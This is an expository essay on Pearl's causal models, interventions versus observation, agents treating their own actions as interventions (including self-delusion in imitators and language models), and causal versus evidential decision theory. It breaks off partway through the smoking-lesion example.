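# Pearl's interventions, what an agent's actuators can bring about, and how goals are attributed

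## Observing a variable and setting it: Pearl's causal models

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the variables in a system affect one another. It describes which values tend to occur together, as an ordinary statistical model does, but also what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. The best-known version, developed by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, distinguishes between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. A doctor who notices that patients on a certain drug survive more often is observing a variable. A health official who orders the drug for everybody is setting it, and survival may go down as a result.

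The distinction matters to the theory of agency in two ways. First, it bears on what an agent (a person, an animal, a firm, a machine) can bring about. An agent changes its surroundings through its actuators, the parts of it that act on the outside world, so what it can bring about depends on what happens when those parts take one setting rather than another. Second, it bears on how goals are attributed. Someone watching a system may suspect that it acts as it does because of the results, but watching may not be enough to find out, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour when nobody intervenes. Both questions can be stated precisely in Pearl's framework, which requires a few definitions.

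### Equations, random terms and arrows

The usual illustration, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, involves air pressure, a barometer and a storm. Low pressure makes the barometer read low, and low pressure also brings storms. The barometer has no effect on the weather. To put numbers on this, suppose that pressure is low on 30% of days, that the barometer shows the true state of the pressure 95% of the time, and that a storm comes on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the rest. Call the pressure Z, the reading X and the storm Y. Three equations then describe how each variable gets its value:

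- Z = U_Z, where U_Z is "low" with probability 0.3 and "normal" with probability 0.7.
- X = Z if U_X = 1, and X is the opposite of Z if U_X = 0, where U_X = 1 with probability 0.95.
- Y = storm if U_Y is below 0.8 on a low-pressure day, or below 0.1 on a normal one, where U_Y is a random number between 0 and 1, all values equally likely.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines a structural causal model by four ingredients: a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model; a set V of variables that the model explains; a function for each variable in V, which gives its value from some of the other variables in V and some of those in U; and a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables. The members of V that enter a variable's function are its parents, or direct causes. Each equation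 is a one-way assignment. For example, pressure produces the reading on a gauge, so the equation can't be rearranged, as it could in algebra, to make the reading produce the pressure. The paper also excludes causal cycles, so the values of the background variables determine the values of all the others.

A graph of the model shows which variables depend directly on which others, but omits the numbers and the form of the functions. It has a node for each variable in V and an arrow from each parent to its child, so the barometer's graph is X ← Z → Y. The most informative feature of this graph is the missing arrow between X and Y.

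Left to itself, the model generates an observational distribution. Each possible state u of the background leads through the equations to one outcome, and the probability of an outcome is the total probability of the states that lead to it:

P(y) = Σ P(u), summed over all u for which Y(u) = y.

Here Y(u) is the value that the equations yield for Y when the background is u. To represent an action that sets X to some value x, Pearl uses the operation do(X = x). It deletes the equation for X, puts the constant x in its place, and leaves every other equation and the distribution P(U) as they were. On the graph it removes all arrows into X. The altered model generates the interventional distribution:

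P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(u), summed over all u for which Y_x(u) = y,

where Y_x(u) is the value of Y under the altered equations. The weights P(u) are the old ones, and only the route from u to the outcome has changed. All this presupposes that the equations are "autonomous", in a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from econometrics: one can disrupt one mechanism without disrupting the others. Whether a push on a real dial is as clean as that depends on how the push comes about.

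The idea of representing an action by altering an equation predates Pearl's work. Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to econometrics, first to Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and then to Jacob Marschak and Herbert Simon. Strotz and Wold made the operation explicit in 1960 and called it "wiping out". *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) credits Haavelmo with being the first to see that economic models could guide policy. The link to graphs came later. At a congress in Uppsala in 1991, Pearl saw Peter Spirtes show a slide of how a causal diagram changes when somebody manipulates a variable, and he has described that slide as the key to his own account. Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines published their theory in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* in 1993. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) then showed how to use the diagrams to decide whether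 a given set of assumptions is enough to derive causal effects from non-experimental data, and Pearl's book *Causality* followed in 2000. *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2010) presents his models as a natural generalisation of the equations that econometricians and social scientists used in the 1950s and 1960s.

### The barometer, left alone and set

Three two-valued variables give eight possible kinds of day. The table gives the probability of each, first when nobody interferes and then when someone holds the dial at "low".

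| Pressure | Reading | Storm | Left alone | do(reading = low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | yes | 0.2280 | 0.24 |
| low | low | no | 0.0570 | 0.06 |
| normal | low | yes | 0.0035 | 0.07 |
| normal | low | no | 0.0315 | 0.63 |
| low | normal | yes | 0.0120 | 0 |
| low | normal | no | 0.0030 | 0 |
| normal | normal | yes | 0.0665 | 0 |
| normal | normal | no | 0.5985 | 0 |

Every entry in the "left alone" column is a product of three numbers. The top one is 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.8: low pressure, a correct reading, and a storm given low pressure. The first four rows add up to 0.32, which is how often the barometer reads low. Storms account for 0.2280 + 0.0035 = 0.2315 of that, so

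P(storm | reading low) = 0.2315 / 0.32 ≈ 0.72.

In the other column the barometer's accuracy has dropped out of the products, because the reading no longer depends on the pressure. The top entry is just 0.3 × 0.8. Adding the two storm rows gives

P(storm | do(reading low)) = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31,

and 0.31 is also the plain probability of a storm on any day. The gap between 0.72 and 0.31 comes entirely from the pressure. Someone who sees an undisturbed barometer read low has good evidence about the air, and the probability of low pressure rises from 0.3 to about 0.89. Someone who has pushed the needle down has learned nothing about the air, and the probability stays at 0.3.

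For the pressure itself, observing and setting give the same probability of a storm. P(storm | pressure low) and P(storm | do(pressure low)) are both 0.8, because the pressure has no parents in this model and the intervention therefore removes no arrows. Observing and setting a variable give different probabilities when the variable and the outcome share a common cause, called a confounder. Here the pressure confounds the reading and the storm.

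Confounding can make a drug that lowers overall survival appear to raise it. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital in which 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. If the hospital gave everyone the drug, 25% would survive, and if it gave the drug to nobody, 40% would. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug raises their survival from 70% to 100% and lowers everybody else's from 30% to zero. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and physicians mostly prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension. So most of the people who take the drug are resistant patients, who benefit from it and would have been more likely than the others to survive without it.

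### Why observation alone leaves the effects open

Both examples gave the full model, so finding the interventional distribution took only arithmetic. Usually an investigator has only observations. Could enough of them yield the 0.31?

A rival model of just the pressure and the reading could have the reading cause the pressure. The reading is low with probability 0.32, and the probability of low pressure is then about 0.89 after a low reading and 0.02 after a normal one. This is absurd as physics, but it matches the original model on every observable frequency. The two models differ under do(reading = low), where the probability of low pressure is 0.3 in the original and about 0.89 in the rival. The joint distribution of pressure and reading gives no reason to prefer either answer.

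Two variables can be uncorrelated even when setting one affects the other, as a pair of models from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. In the first model, one coin decides whether a patient gets a treatment and a separate coin decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. The second model also has two hidden coins, but the patient gets the treatment when the coins match. The patient recovers if coin 1 shows heads, and would also recover if treated when coin 1 shows tails and coin 2 shows heads. That last case never arises without an intervention, because patients whose coins differ don't get the treatment. In both models, each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery has probability 1/4, so treatment and recovery are independent. But if somebody treats every patient, half of them recover in the first model and three quarters in the second.

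These pairs are instances of a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. It concerns three levels of question: what one would observe, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened in a case that in fact went differently. Questions at the third level are counterfactual in the strict sense, such as whether a patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it. For a given model, a level "collapses" into a lower one if every other model that matches it on the lower level also matches it on the higher level. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero. Roughly, this means that a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution over all models has no chance of being in that set.

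Observational data never determine the effects of interventions, because every model has a counterpart with the same observational distribution and different effects. If the variables depend on one another, one can build a second model in which a single hidden background variable produces all of them and none affects any other. If they are independent, one can add a dependence that cancels out in the observed frequencies, as in the pair with the coins. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument and confirms that the exceptional collapses are those from the counterfactual level to the interventional one.

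Experiments also cannot always show what would have happened to a particular patient had their treatment been different. In a modified coin model, a treated patient recovers when coin 2 shows heads, and an untreated patient recovers when it shows tails. Treating everybody and treating nobody both give 50% recovery, as they would if the treatment were useless. But in this model, any patient who died after treatment would certainly have lived without it, whereas if the treatment were useless, that patient would have died either way.

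Researchers have more recently asked how much information observations leave out. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) presents a family of models in which a fixed-length description is enough to answer every observational question, but answering the interventional ones takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the model's size, even with unlimited data. This is a worst case and may reveal little about typical systems. The theorem, for its part, concerns what follows from observations alone, and investigators nearly always add something to them.

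### What a graph adds

The usual addition is the graph. Suppose that an investigator knows which variables are parents of which, without knowing the functions, and that the background terms of different variables are independent of one another. Then the observational distribution is enough to compute every interventional one, through the truncated factorisation:

P(v | do(x)) = Π P(v_i | pa_i), the product running over every variable V_i that nobody has set.

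In this formula, v is a list of values, one for each variable, and any list that disagrees with x has probability zero. V_i is a single variable, v_i is its value in the list, and pa_i are the values of its parents. Without an intervention, the product would run over all the variables, as in the "left alone" column of the table. The intervention removes the factors of the variables it sets, which is why the barometer's 0.95 disappeared.

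Often the question is only about one variable X and one outcome Y, and measuring everything else would be a waste. The back-door adjustment formula covers many such cases:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

Here z ranges over the values of some set Z of other measured variables, P(y | x, z) is the observed frequency of y among cases with those values of X and Z, and P(z) is how common z is overall. The ordinary conditional probability, Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x), differs only in using the weights P(z | x) instead of P(z). For the barometer, the adjusted sum is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31, and the ordinary one is about 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.72.

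The set Z must block every back-door path between X and Y, and it must contain no descendant of X, meaning no variable that X affects directly or through other variables. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* defines a back-door path as a path in the graph between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y. Z blocks a path if it includes a variable that passes influence along it, either as a link in a chain or as a common cause. A path is also blocked where two of its arrows meet head to head, unless Z includes the variable at that point or one of its effects.

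The parents of X always qualify if they have all been measured, and *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* gives this version of the formula, following Pearl's book. Among cases where X's parents have the same values, X varies only because of its own random term. If the background terms are independent, that variation can affect Y only through X, so within such a group Y has the same distribution whether we observe X = x or set X to x.

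In the hospital example, the confounder is resistance, which may be impossible to measure. But resistance affects prescriptions only through hypertension, so choosing hypertension as Z and adjusting for it blocks the path without measuring resistance. About 24% of the patients have hypertension, and all of these survive if treated. Of the other 76%, about 1.6% survive if treated. Weighting these survival rates by each group's share of all patients gives 25%, the true survival rate if everyone is treated.

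When an unmeasured confounder acts directly on both X and Y, the graph and the observations together may still not be enough to determine how setting X affects Y. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two models. In both, a hidden fair coin determines X, so X always equals the coin unless someone intervenes. When X and the coin agree, Y depends on X and a second random term. When they disagree, Y is always 0 in one model and always 1 in the other. They never disagree without an intervention, so the two models have the same observational distribution as well as the same graph. Setting X to 1 makes X and the coin disagree half the time, and the probability that Y = 1 is then 1/8 in the first model and 5/8 in the second.

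### Hard and soft interventions

The operation do(X = x) is a hard intervention: it fixes the variable to one value and cuts it off from its causes. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without fixing it to one value. In the factorisation, it replaces the factor P(x | pa_X) with a different one instead of removing it. (Work on the subject uses several vocabularies here. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites Eberhardt and Scheines, and Korb and colleagues, for analyses of "structural" and "parametric" as well as hard and soft interventions.)

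Suppose somebody replaces the barometer with a worn one that is right only 60% of the time. The reading still depends on the pressure, but less closely, and P(storm | reading low) falls from 0.72 to about 0.37. The probability of a storm stays at 0.31, because changing the barometer can't affect the weather.

A randomised trial is a soft intervention on the definition above, although it removes confounding, which is the main purpose of a hard intervention. The experimenter replaces the old rule for who gets the treatment with a coin toss, so X loses its connection to its former causes, as it does under do(X = x), but continues to vary.

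### Marking the regime

Pearl's notation uses a special operator to distinguish setting a variable from observing it, but a variable can also mark the difference. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2020) attaches to a treatment T a regime variable F_T with three possible values. F_T = 1 means that someone administers the treatment, F_T = 0 that someone administers the control, and F_T = ∅ that the treatment is chosen as it normally would be. P(y | do(t)) is then the probability of y given F_T = t, and *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) rewrites the rules of Pearl's calculus this way. Pearl himself introduced such variables in 1993, but Dawid remarks that Pearl seems to have dropped them soon afterwards for obscure reasons.

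The advantage is that causal assumptions become ordinary statements about independence. The simplest is that Y is independent of F_T given T, which means that the outcome's probability given the treatment a patient received is the same whether or not someone imposed that treatment. Dawid warns that this will often be hard to justify. It is false for the barometer, because given a low reading, the probability of a storm is 0.72 if the dial was free and 0.31 if someone set it. Two weaker statements are true. The pressure is independent of the regime, because setting the dial doesn't change the pressure. The storm is independent of the regime given both the reading and the pressure.

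The back-door formula needs only these two statements. The probability of a storm when someone sets the dial is an average over levels of pressure. For each level, the probability of a storm given that level and the reading is weighted by the probability of that level, with both probabilities taken in the regime where someone sets the dial. By the second statement, the storm probabilities are the same as in undisturbed data, and by the first, so are the weights. The result is Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), in which every term is observable.

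*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) treats a regime variable as a parameter that picks out which distribution applies. On that view, the variable has no probability distribution of its own, although it looks like something one could condition on as evidence. It therefore makes no sense to ask how probable it was that someone would intervene.

Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, makes a bolder claim, namely that interventional probabilities are conditional probabilities of a certain kind. A person who observes a low reading learns that "the reading is low" is true. A person who sets the dial learns more, that this has been *made* true, and good practice is to condition on everything one has learned. According to Huber, the extra information is that we are still in the same context as before, whichever one it is. A context is a full specification of the background variables.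 So one conditions on X = x together with the context u, and then averages over contexts with the probabilities they had before the intervention:

P_x(·) = Σ_u P(· | x, u) P(u).

If the causal model is known, one can condition on the parents of X instead of the whole context, which gives the adjustment formula for parents. For the barometer, this means conditioning on the reading and the pressure while keeping the pressure's weights at 0.3 and 0.7.

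This seems right as a way of writing interventional probabilities, and it makes clear how setting differs from observing, since observing a low reading shifts the weights on the contexts and setting one does not. Huber's stronger conclusion, that we need no further causal assumptions once we know which variables belong to the background, is harder to accept. In a context where the pressure is normal and the barometer is working, the reading cannot be low, so the combination of this context and a low reading has probability zero. Conditioning on that combination is undefined, because the usual definition of conditional probability divides by its probability. Huber notes a problem of this kind and assumes that the standard precautions will deal with it. Someone who has the equations can consult them. But in the hidden coin example, the two models have the same joint distribution over all the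 variables, including the background ones, and still give different answers, 1/8 and 5/8. They differ only in the cases with probability zero, so the values for those cases have to come from the equations or from some other assumption that determines them.

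## Why an agent should treat its own actions as interventions

Nothing in the model led the person to hold the barometer's needle at "low". An agent is rarely in that position, because its choices have causes that may also affect the outcome. We therefore need an argument for why an agent should still treat its own choices as interventions.

In "Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects", the fourth chapter of *Causality*, Pearl distinguishes an act, which is behaviour seen from outside as an effect of somebody's beliefs and circumstances, from an action, which is an option seen from inside by somebody who is still deciding. In the slides for a talk, *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, he calls the first a "compelled act", or an explained reaction, and the second a "free act", or a decision.

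The same movement can be both an act and an action. Suppose an insurer learns that a customer has gone to the doctor. To the insurer, the visit is an act. People often go to the doctor because they are ill, so the insurer should raise its probability that the customer is ill to P(ill | visit). To the customer deciding whether to go, the visit is an action. The customer needs to consider what going would cause, so the relevant quantity is P(ill | do(visit)), and a visit to the doctor doesn't normally make anyone ill. Afterwards, the customer can also treat the visit as an act and ask what prompted it.

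Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, puts the interventional probability into the standard formula for rational choice. Each option x has an expected utility, where U(y) is a number for how good outcome y is for the agent:

EU(x) = Σ_y P(y | do(x)) U(y).

An agent that used P(y | x) instead of P(y | do(x)) would avoid doctors to make illness less likely and tamper with barometers to prevent storms. In the barometer model, the probability of a storm is 0.72 given a low reading and about 0.12 given a normal one, so an agent that conditioned on its choice would fix the needle at "normal". Under intervention, the probability is 0.31 wherever the agent sets the needle.

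A less obvious case is the drug example in Pearl's slides, where 60% of treated men recover against 70% of untreated men, and 20% of treated women against 30% of untreated women. Yet among all 80 patients, 50% of the treated recover against 40% of the untreated, because men recover more often than women and make up 30 of the 40 treated patients but only 10 of the 40 untreated. Suppose a patient's sex is not recorded. Conditioning on the drug raises the probability that the patient is a man from 1/2 to 3/4, so the drug appears to help. But giving people a drug doesn't change their sex. If that probability stays at 1/2, the probability of recovery is 40% with the drug and 50% without it.

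Pearl says in a rhyme that nobody deciding whether to perform an act should use the evidence it provides about its causes. In the same slides he describes free will as an illusion that needs a computational explanation, so cutting the arrows into a choice is part of how an agent deliberates and doesn't imply that the choice has no causes. Decision theorists have long disputed whether the rule holds when an agent knows that its choice shares a cause with the outcome.

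### The prize and the frog

The barometer mistake is much easier to make when an agent acts on a model of somebody else's behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small example. There are two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. An expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. An imitator has learned a perfectly accurate model of what happens when the expert plays, but nobody tells the imitator where the prize is.

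Call the location of the prize Θ, the chosen box A and its contents O. The model has three parts:

- P(Θ = 1) = P(Θ = 2) = 1/2.
- P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise, because the expert always chooses correctly.
- O is the prize if a = θ, and the frog otherwise.

The location affects both the choice and the contents, so it is a confounder. Anyone watching the expert can make good use of this. Before the expert moves, each location has probability 1/2. If the expert then opens box 1, the prize must be there, so P(θ | a) is 1 for θ = a and 0 for the other location. The probability of a prize is

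P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

When the imitator plays, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being the expert's choice, so the imitator picks one at random with those probabilities. If it then conditions on its choice as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, whichever box that is. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion because the agent takes its own action as evidence about the world.

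If the imitator instead treats its choice as an intervention, the rule P(a | θ) drops out of the model and the choice reveals nothing about the location. P(θ | do(a)) is still 1/2 for each box, and the back-door formula gives

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The answer of 1 is correct for the expert but wrong for the imitator, even though the imitator's model contains nothing false about the boxes or the expert. The error comes from applying the expert's rule for choosing to the imitator's uninformed choice.

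To intervene correctly, the imitator also has to know which variable causes which. Suppose a stagehand waits until someone chooses a box, then puts the prize in it. The location and the choice would still match every time, but now the choice would cause the location. Ortega and colleagues point out that intervening on the choice would then fix the location too. The imitator would therefore be right to expect the prize in the box it chose.

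### What the intervention discards

After the imitator has opened a box and looked inside, it has two things to reason from, its choice and the contents. Treating the choice as evidence gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means "proportional to": one computes the product for each θ and rescales so that the results add up to 1. Treating the choice as an intervention gives

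P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

Both calculations include P(θ), the probability of each location before anyone chose a box, and P(o | θ, a), which measures how well each location accounts for the contents of the opened box. They differ only in that the intervention leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen this box if the prize were at θ.

Suppose the imitator opens box 1 and finds the frog. If it treats its choice as an intervention, the product for box 1 is 1/2 × 0 = 0 and the product for box 2 is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, so the prize is certainly in box 2. If it treats its choice as evidence, the products are 1/2 × 1 × 0 and 1/2 × 0 × 1. Both are zero because an expert never finds the frog. What the imitator saw is impossible under its model, so it can draw no conclusion from it.

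The correct formula still includes the action, in P(o | θ, a), because a frog in box 1 and a frog in box 2 have opposite implications. The agent learns from the effects of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

### Many actions in a row

An agent that acts repeatedly builds up a history of actions and observations. The same reasoning applies at each step. Past actions enter as interventions and past observations as evidence, so the agent draws its next action from

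P(a_{t+1} | do(a_1, …, a_t), o_1, …, o_t).

When a single hidden factor θ stays fixed throughout, this equals a weighted average of what the expert would do under each value of θ:

Σ_θ P(a_{t+1} | θ, history) × P(θ | do(a_1, …, a_t), o_1, …, o_t).

The weights start at P(θ). After each step, the agent multiplies them by the probability of the new observation under each θ and rescales. It never multiplies by the probability of its own action.

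In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2010), Ortega and Braun derived this formula, the Bayesian control rule, from a different starting point. They assumed one expert for each environment an agent might face, and looked for the single agent that would stay closest on average to the right expert without knowing which expert that is. They measured closeness by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The solution is ordinary Bayesian prediction if the agent only observes, and the Bayesian control rule if it also acts. But the quantity they minimise already treats past actions as interventions, so the derivation gives little independent reason to treat them that way.

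To carry out the rule, the agent draws one value of θ at random according to the current weights, does what the expert would do if that value were the true one, and updates the weights on the result. This is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments and which is now a common way to balance using current knowledge against learning more. It was usually justified by the fact that it worked. In *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, Ortega and Braun (2013) describe it as a superposition of optimal policies, each weighted by the posterior probability of the environment it suits. An agent that still gives some weight to several hypotheses will try out the behaviour appropriate to each, so it explores without being separately instructed to.

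Ortega and colleagues compare the two treatments of past actions on five slot machines, or "arms". One arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator doesn't know which arm is best, so it starts by assigning each a 1/5 probability of being the best.

Suppose the imitator tries arm 3 and wins nothing, which should count against arm 3. If it treats its choice as an intervention, the product of prior and likelihood is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for arm 3 and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 for each other arm, so the probability that arm 3 is best falls from 0.20 to about 0.08. If it treats the choice as evidence, the product for arm 3 is also multiplied by 0.6 and each of the others by 0.1. The products become 0.03 and 0.015, and the probability that arm 3 is best rises to 0.33. The choice multiplies the odds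 of arm 3 against any other arm by six, while a failure divides them only by three, so the imitator becomes more confident in the arm it picks whether it wins or loses.

Ortega and colleagues print three runs for each treatment. The imitator that conditioned on its actions settled on a wrong arm in two of its runs. In one run it chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. The imitator that intervened found the best arm in all three of its runs, and chose it at least eight times in the last ten rounds. Three runs are few, and the choices in them are oddly repetitive. With the probabilities given, even an imitator certain of the best arm should pick it only 60% of the time, as the expert does. Perhaps the runs come from a less noisy expert than the one described. The calculation for a single pull doesn't depend on these runs.

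Ortega and colleagues state that the rule converges to the expert's behaviour under broad conditions. It probably does not converge when an early mistake is irreversible, because the agent has to act before it knows enough to act well.

### Language models and their own words

The 2021 paper is mainly about sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items so far. Language models learn from text by people who often knew things they didn't write down. Somebody who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu, so in the training data the sentence is good evidence about the menu. When a language model generates the same sentence by sampling from its own predictions, nobody has looked at a menu, so the sentence isn't evidence about it. But the model's next prediction depends on the words it generated in the same way as on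 the user's words.

The paper opens with an imaginary fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has twice corrected the order to tacos. The example illustrates the mechanism but can't show how often real systems fail this way. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the user's words reveal most of what matters, and large when they are ambiguous. They also warn against training a model on its own earlier output, because its old guesses would then look like evidence.

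The remedy requires an expert present during training. The agent predicts the expert's next action, samples an action from that prediction, and continues from there. The expert, who knows the hidden factor, then reveals what they would have done at that point. Training penalises the agent for giving the expert's choice a low probability, whatever the agent did. Because the agent sampled its earlier actions without knowing the hidden factor, those actions carry no extra information about it, and the agent learns not to infer anything from them.

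Recorded demonstrations are not enough in general. If the agent chooses something that the expert didn't, the recording doesn't show what would happen next. Another recording may begin with the agent's choice, but it may come from a task with a different hidden factor. Collecting more recordings doesn't fix this, as with the hidden coins, so one has to add assumptions about what the expert knew.

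### When the distinction makes no difference

Conditioning and intervening agree if the agent can observe the hidden factor. If an imitator knows where the prize is, it gets the same answer either way, because P(prize | θ, a) = P(prize | θ, do(a)). Conditioning on its own action misleads an agent only if P(a | θ) varies with θ. If the agent has already observed everything that guided the expert's choice, P(a | θ) is the same for every remaining hypothesis and cancels. This may be nearly true when observations are very rich. For instance, a good video of the road contains most of what a driver reacts to.

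The imitator could also avoid the error by building a second model in which its own random pick replaces the expert's rule. This replacement is a soft intervention in the sense of the last section. In the second model, the choice is independent of the location, so ordinary conditioning gives 1/2. The imitator can get the same answer directly from the model of the expert by treating its choice as do(a).

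Engineers who design controllers rarely meet the problem, because their probabilistic model doesn't include the controller. The model has one distribution over outcomes for each possible action, and the action only selects which one applies. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) describes interventions in the same way. The value that somebody sets becomes a fixed index for an external control signal and is no longer the value of a random variable. So when a control engineer "conditions" on an action, the resulting formula correctly omits the term P(a | θ), which was never in the model.

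A model that leaves out the controller gives actions no probabilities, so an agent can't use it to learn from watching others act. A spectator can learn a great deal from the expert's choice of box, but not by using the engineer's model. An agent that learns both from other people's acts and from the results of its own actions needs a model that gives probabilities to those acts, but it has to suspend these probabilities when the action is its own.

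### Telling one's own actions apart

All this assumes that the agent knows which events are its own actions. An imitator becomes deluded if it mistakes its own choice for the expert's. If it instead mistakes the expert's choice for its own, it ignores its only clue, and its credence stays at 1/2 when it could have been certain.

Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, points out that decision theory, control theory and artificial intelligence all take the division between actions and observations as given. On his account, a subject marks an event as its own by treating it as an intervention. He leaves three questions open: what criterion the subject uses and how arbitrary it is, whether the subject has to learn this criterion as it learns any other hypothesis, and whether it gains anything from distinguishing itself from the world.

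The subject's model after the intervention doesn't contain enough information to recover its earlier model. Suppose the subject was equally likely to set a barometer low or high, and sets it low. In its altered model, "low" has probability 1 and is independent of whatever used to influence the reading. A model in which the reading had always been low, for reasons unrelated to the subject, could look just the same.

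Adding a variable to the model for what the subject knew leads to a regress. Ortega considers this with two urns, one holding mostly black balls and the other mostly white, which somebody has swapped with probability 1/2. A player who knows whether they were swapped keeps the left urn with probability 1/4 if they were and 3/4 if they were not. If a player who doesn't know keeps the left urn and then conditions on having done so, the probability of a swap falls from 1/2 to 1/4, though the player has learned nothing. A variable for "the player knows about the swap" would separate the two cases, but the player might not know its value either, which would call for another variable, and so on without end.

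The regress seems less serious than Ortega suggests. Players usually know whether they saw the urns being swapped, and when they know this, one extra variable is enough. Dawid's regime variable, which marks whether somebody set a treatment or it arose in the normal way, serves the same purpose if its value is known. So the regress argument comes back to the original problem of how an agent knows which regime it is in.

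One of Ortega's examples shows fairly clearly why an agent should distinguish its actions from its observations. A visitor from another planet wonders whether the weather controls the barometer or the barometer controls the weather, and thinks each equally likely. Low readings go with sunshine three times out of four, and rain and sunshine are equally common. If the visitor observes a low reading and then rain, the two hypotheses remain equally likely, because both predict this combination equally often. If the visitor sets the reading low and then sees rain, the probability that the weather controls the barometer rises to 2/3, because rain had a probability of 1/2 under the first hypothesis but only 1/4 under the second. A visitor that treated the low reading it had set as an observation would miss this evidence about what causes what.

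An event should count as an agent's action if, given what the agent already knew, nothing hidden that matters to the outcome also influenced the event. Counting everything the agent's body does would not work, because some movements carry information the agent has not yet taken into account. Somebody whose hand jerks back from a pan, for example, has learned that the pan is hot, and would be wrong to ignore the movement because it was their own. Whether an event meets the criterion depends on its causes, so the agent can be wrong about it and can learn about it, which suggests that the answer to Ortega's second question is yes. Ortega concludes that a subject can classify an event without ambiguity only when it has no competing explanation for the event.

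Animals have a mechanism that helps them treat their own actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues note that when the brain's motor system issues a command, it sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then discount the sensations that the movement produces. Some researchers think this is why people can't tickle themselves. But the copy records only the command, and the movement may not follow if the arm is numb or somebody is holding it. In that case the command is the action, and what the arm does is an observation. The person can learn from it that something interfered with the movement.

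## When the choice itself has causes: the objection from decision theory

An account of choice can easily leave out a numb arm that fails to move, but a deliberate choice is harder to handle when its causes also affect the outcome the agent cares about. Decision theorists divide into two camps over such cases. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the option that would be the best news, and so weight outcomes by P(y | x). Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the option with the best expected effects. The interventionist version weights outcomes by P(y | do(x)), as Pearl's formula for expected utility does.

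### The argument for setting the action

The interventionist version goes back to Clark Glymour and his student Christopher Meek. In 1994, Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued that much of the dispute is misplaced, because the two camps condition on different events. One camp conditions on the event that the agent smokes, say, and the other on an action that brings the smoking about. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, reconstructs the case for conditioning on the action. With its steps spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

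1. To deliberate is to compare the outcomes of one's options, so an agent needs a probability for each outcome given each option.
2. A genuine choice is free of the causes that normally produce the behaviour. In a causal model, it is a separate variable with an arrow into the behaviour and no arrows into itself.
3. A variable with no causes in the model is independent of everything it doesn't affect.
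4. So an agent's choice is no evidence about anything it doesn't affect, and the agent should give those things the same probability under every option.

The conclusion amounts to cutting the arrows into the behaviour. Both camps accept step 1, but step 2 is contentious. Step 3 follows from the causal Markov condition, an axiom of causal modelling which implies that two variables are independent unless one affects the other, they share a cause, or somebody has conditioned on something they both affect.

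According to Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, Glymour and Meek argue that an agent who thinks of herself as intervening will follow the causal theorist's advice, and that an agent who doesn't will follow the evidential theorist's. They take no stand on which of these agents is right about herself. Pearl does, because he treats any option an agent is still deliberating about as an action rather than an act. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, reads Glymour and Meek's 1994 paper as a proposal to understand causal decision theory in terms of interventions, and extends the method to cases with crystal balls and time travellers.

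### The smoking lesion

In the standard test case, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher proposed a common cause of this kind for real smokers, but he turned out to be wrong. Suppose 30% of people have the lesion. Of these, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. Whether or not they smoke, 50% of people with the lesion get cancer, as do 5% of people without it.

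Smokers make up 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 of the population, and about 63% of them have the lesion. Among non-smokers, the share is about 10%. The cancer rates are therefore

P(cancer | smoke) ≈ 0.632 × 0.5 + 0.368 × 0.05 ≈ 0.33,

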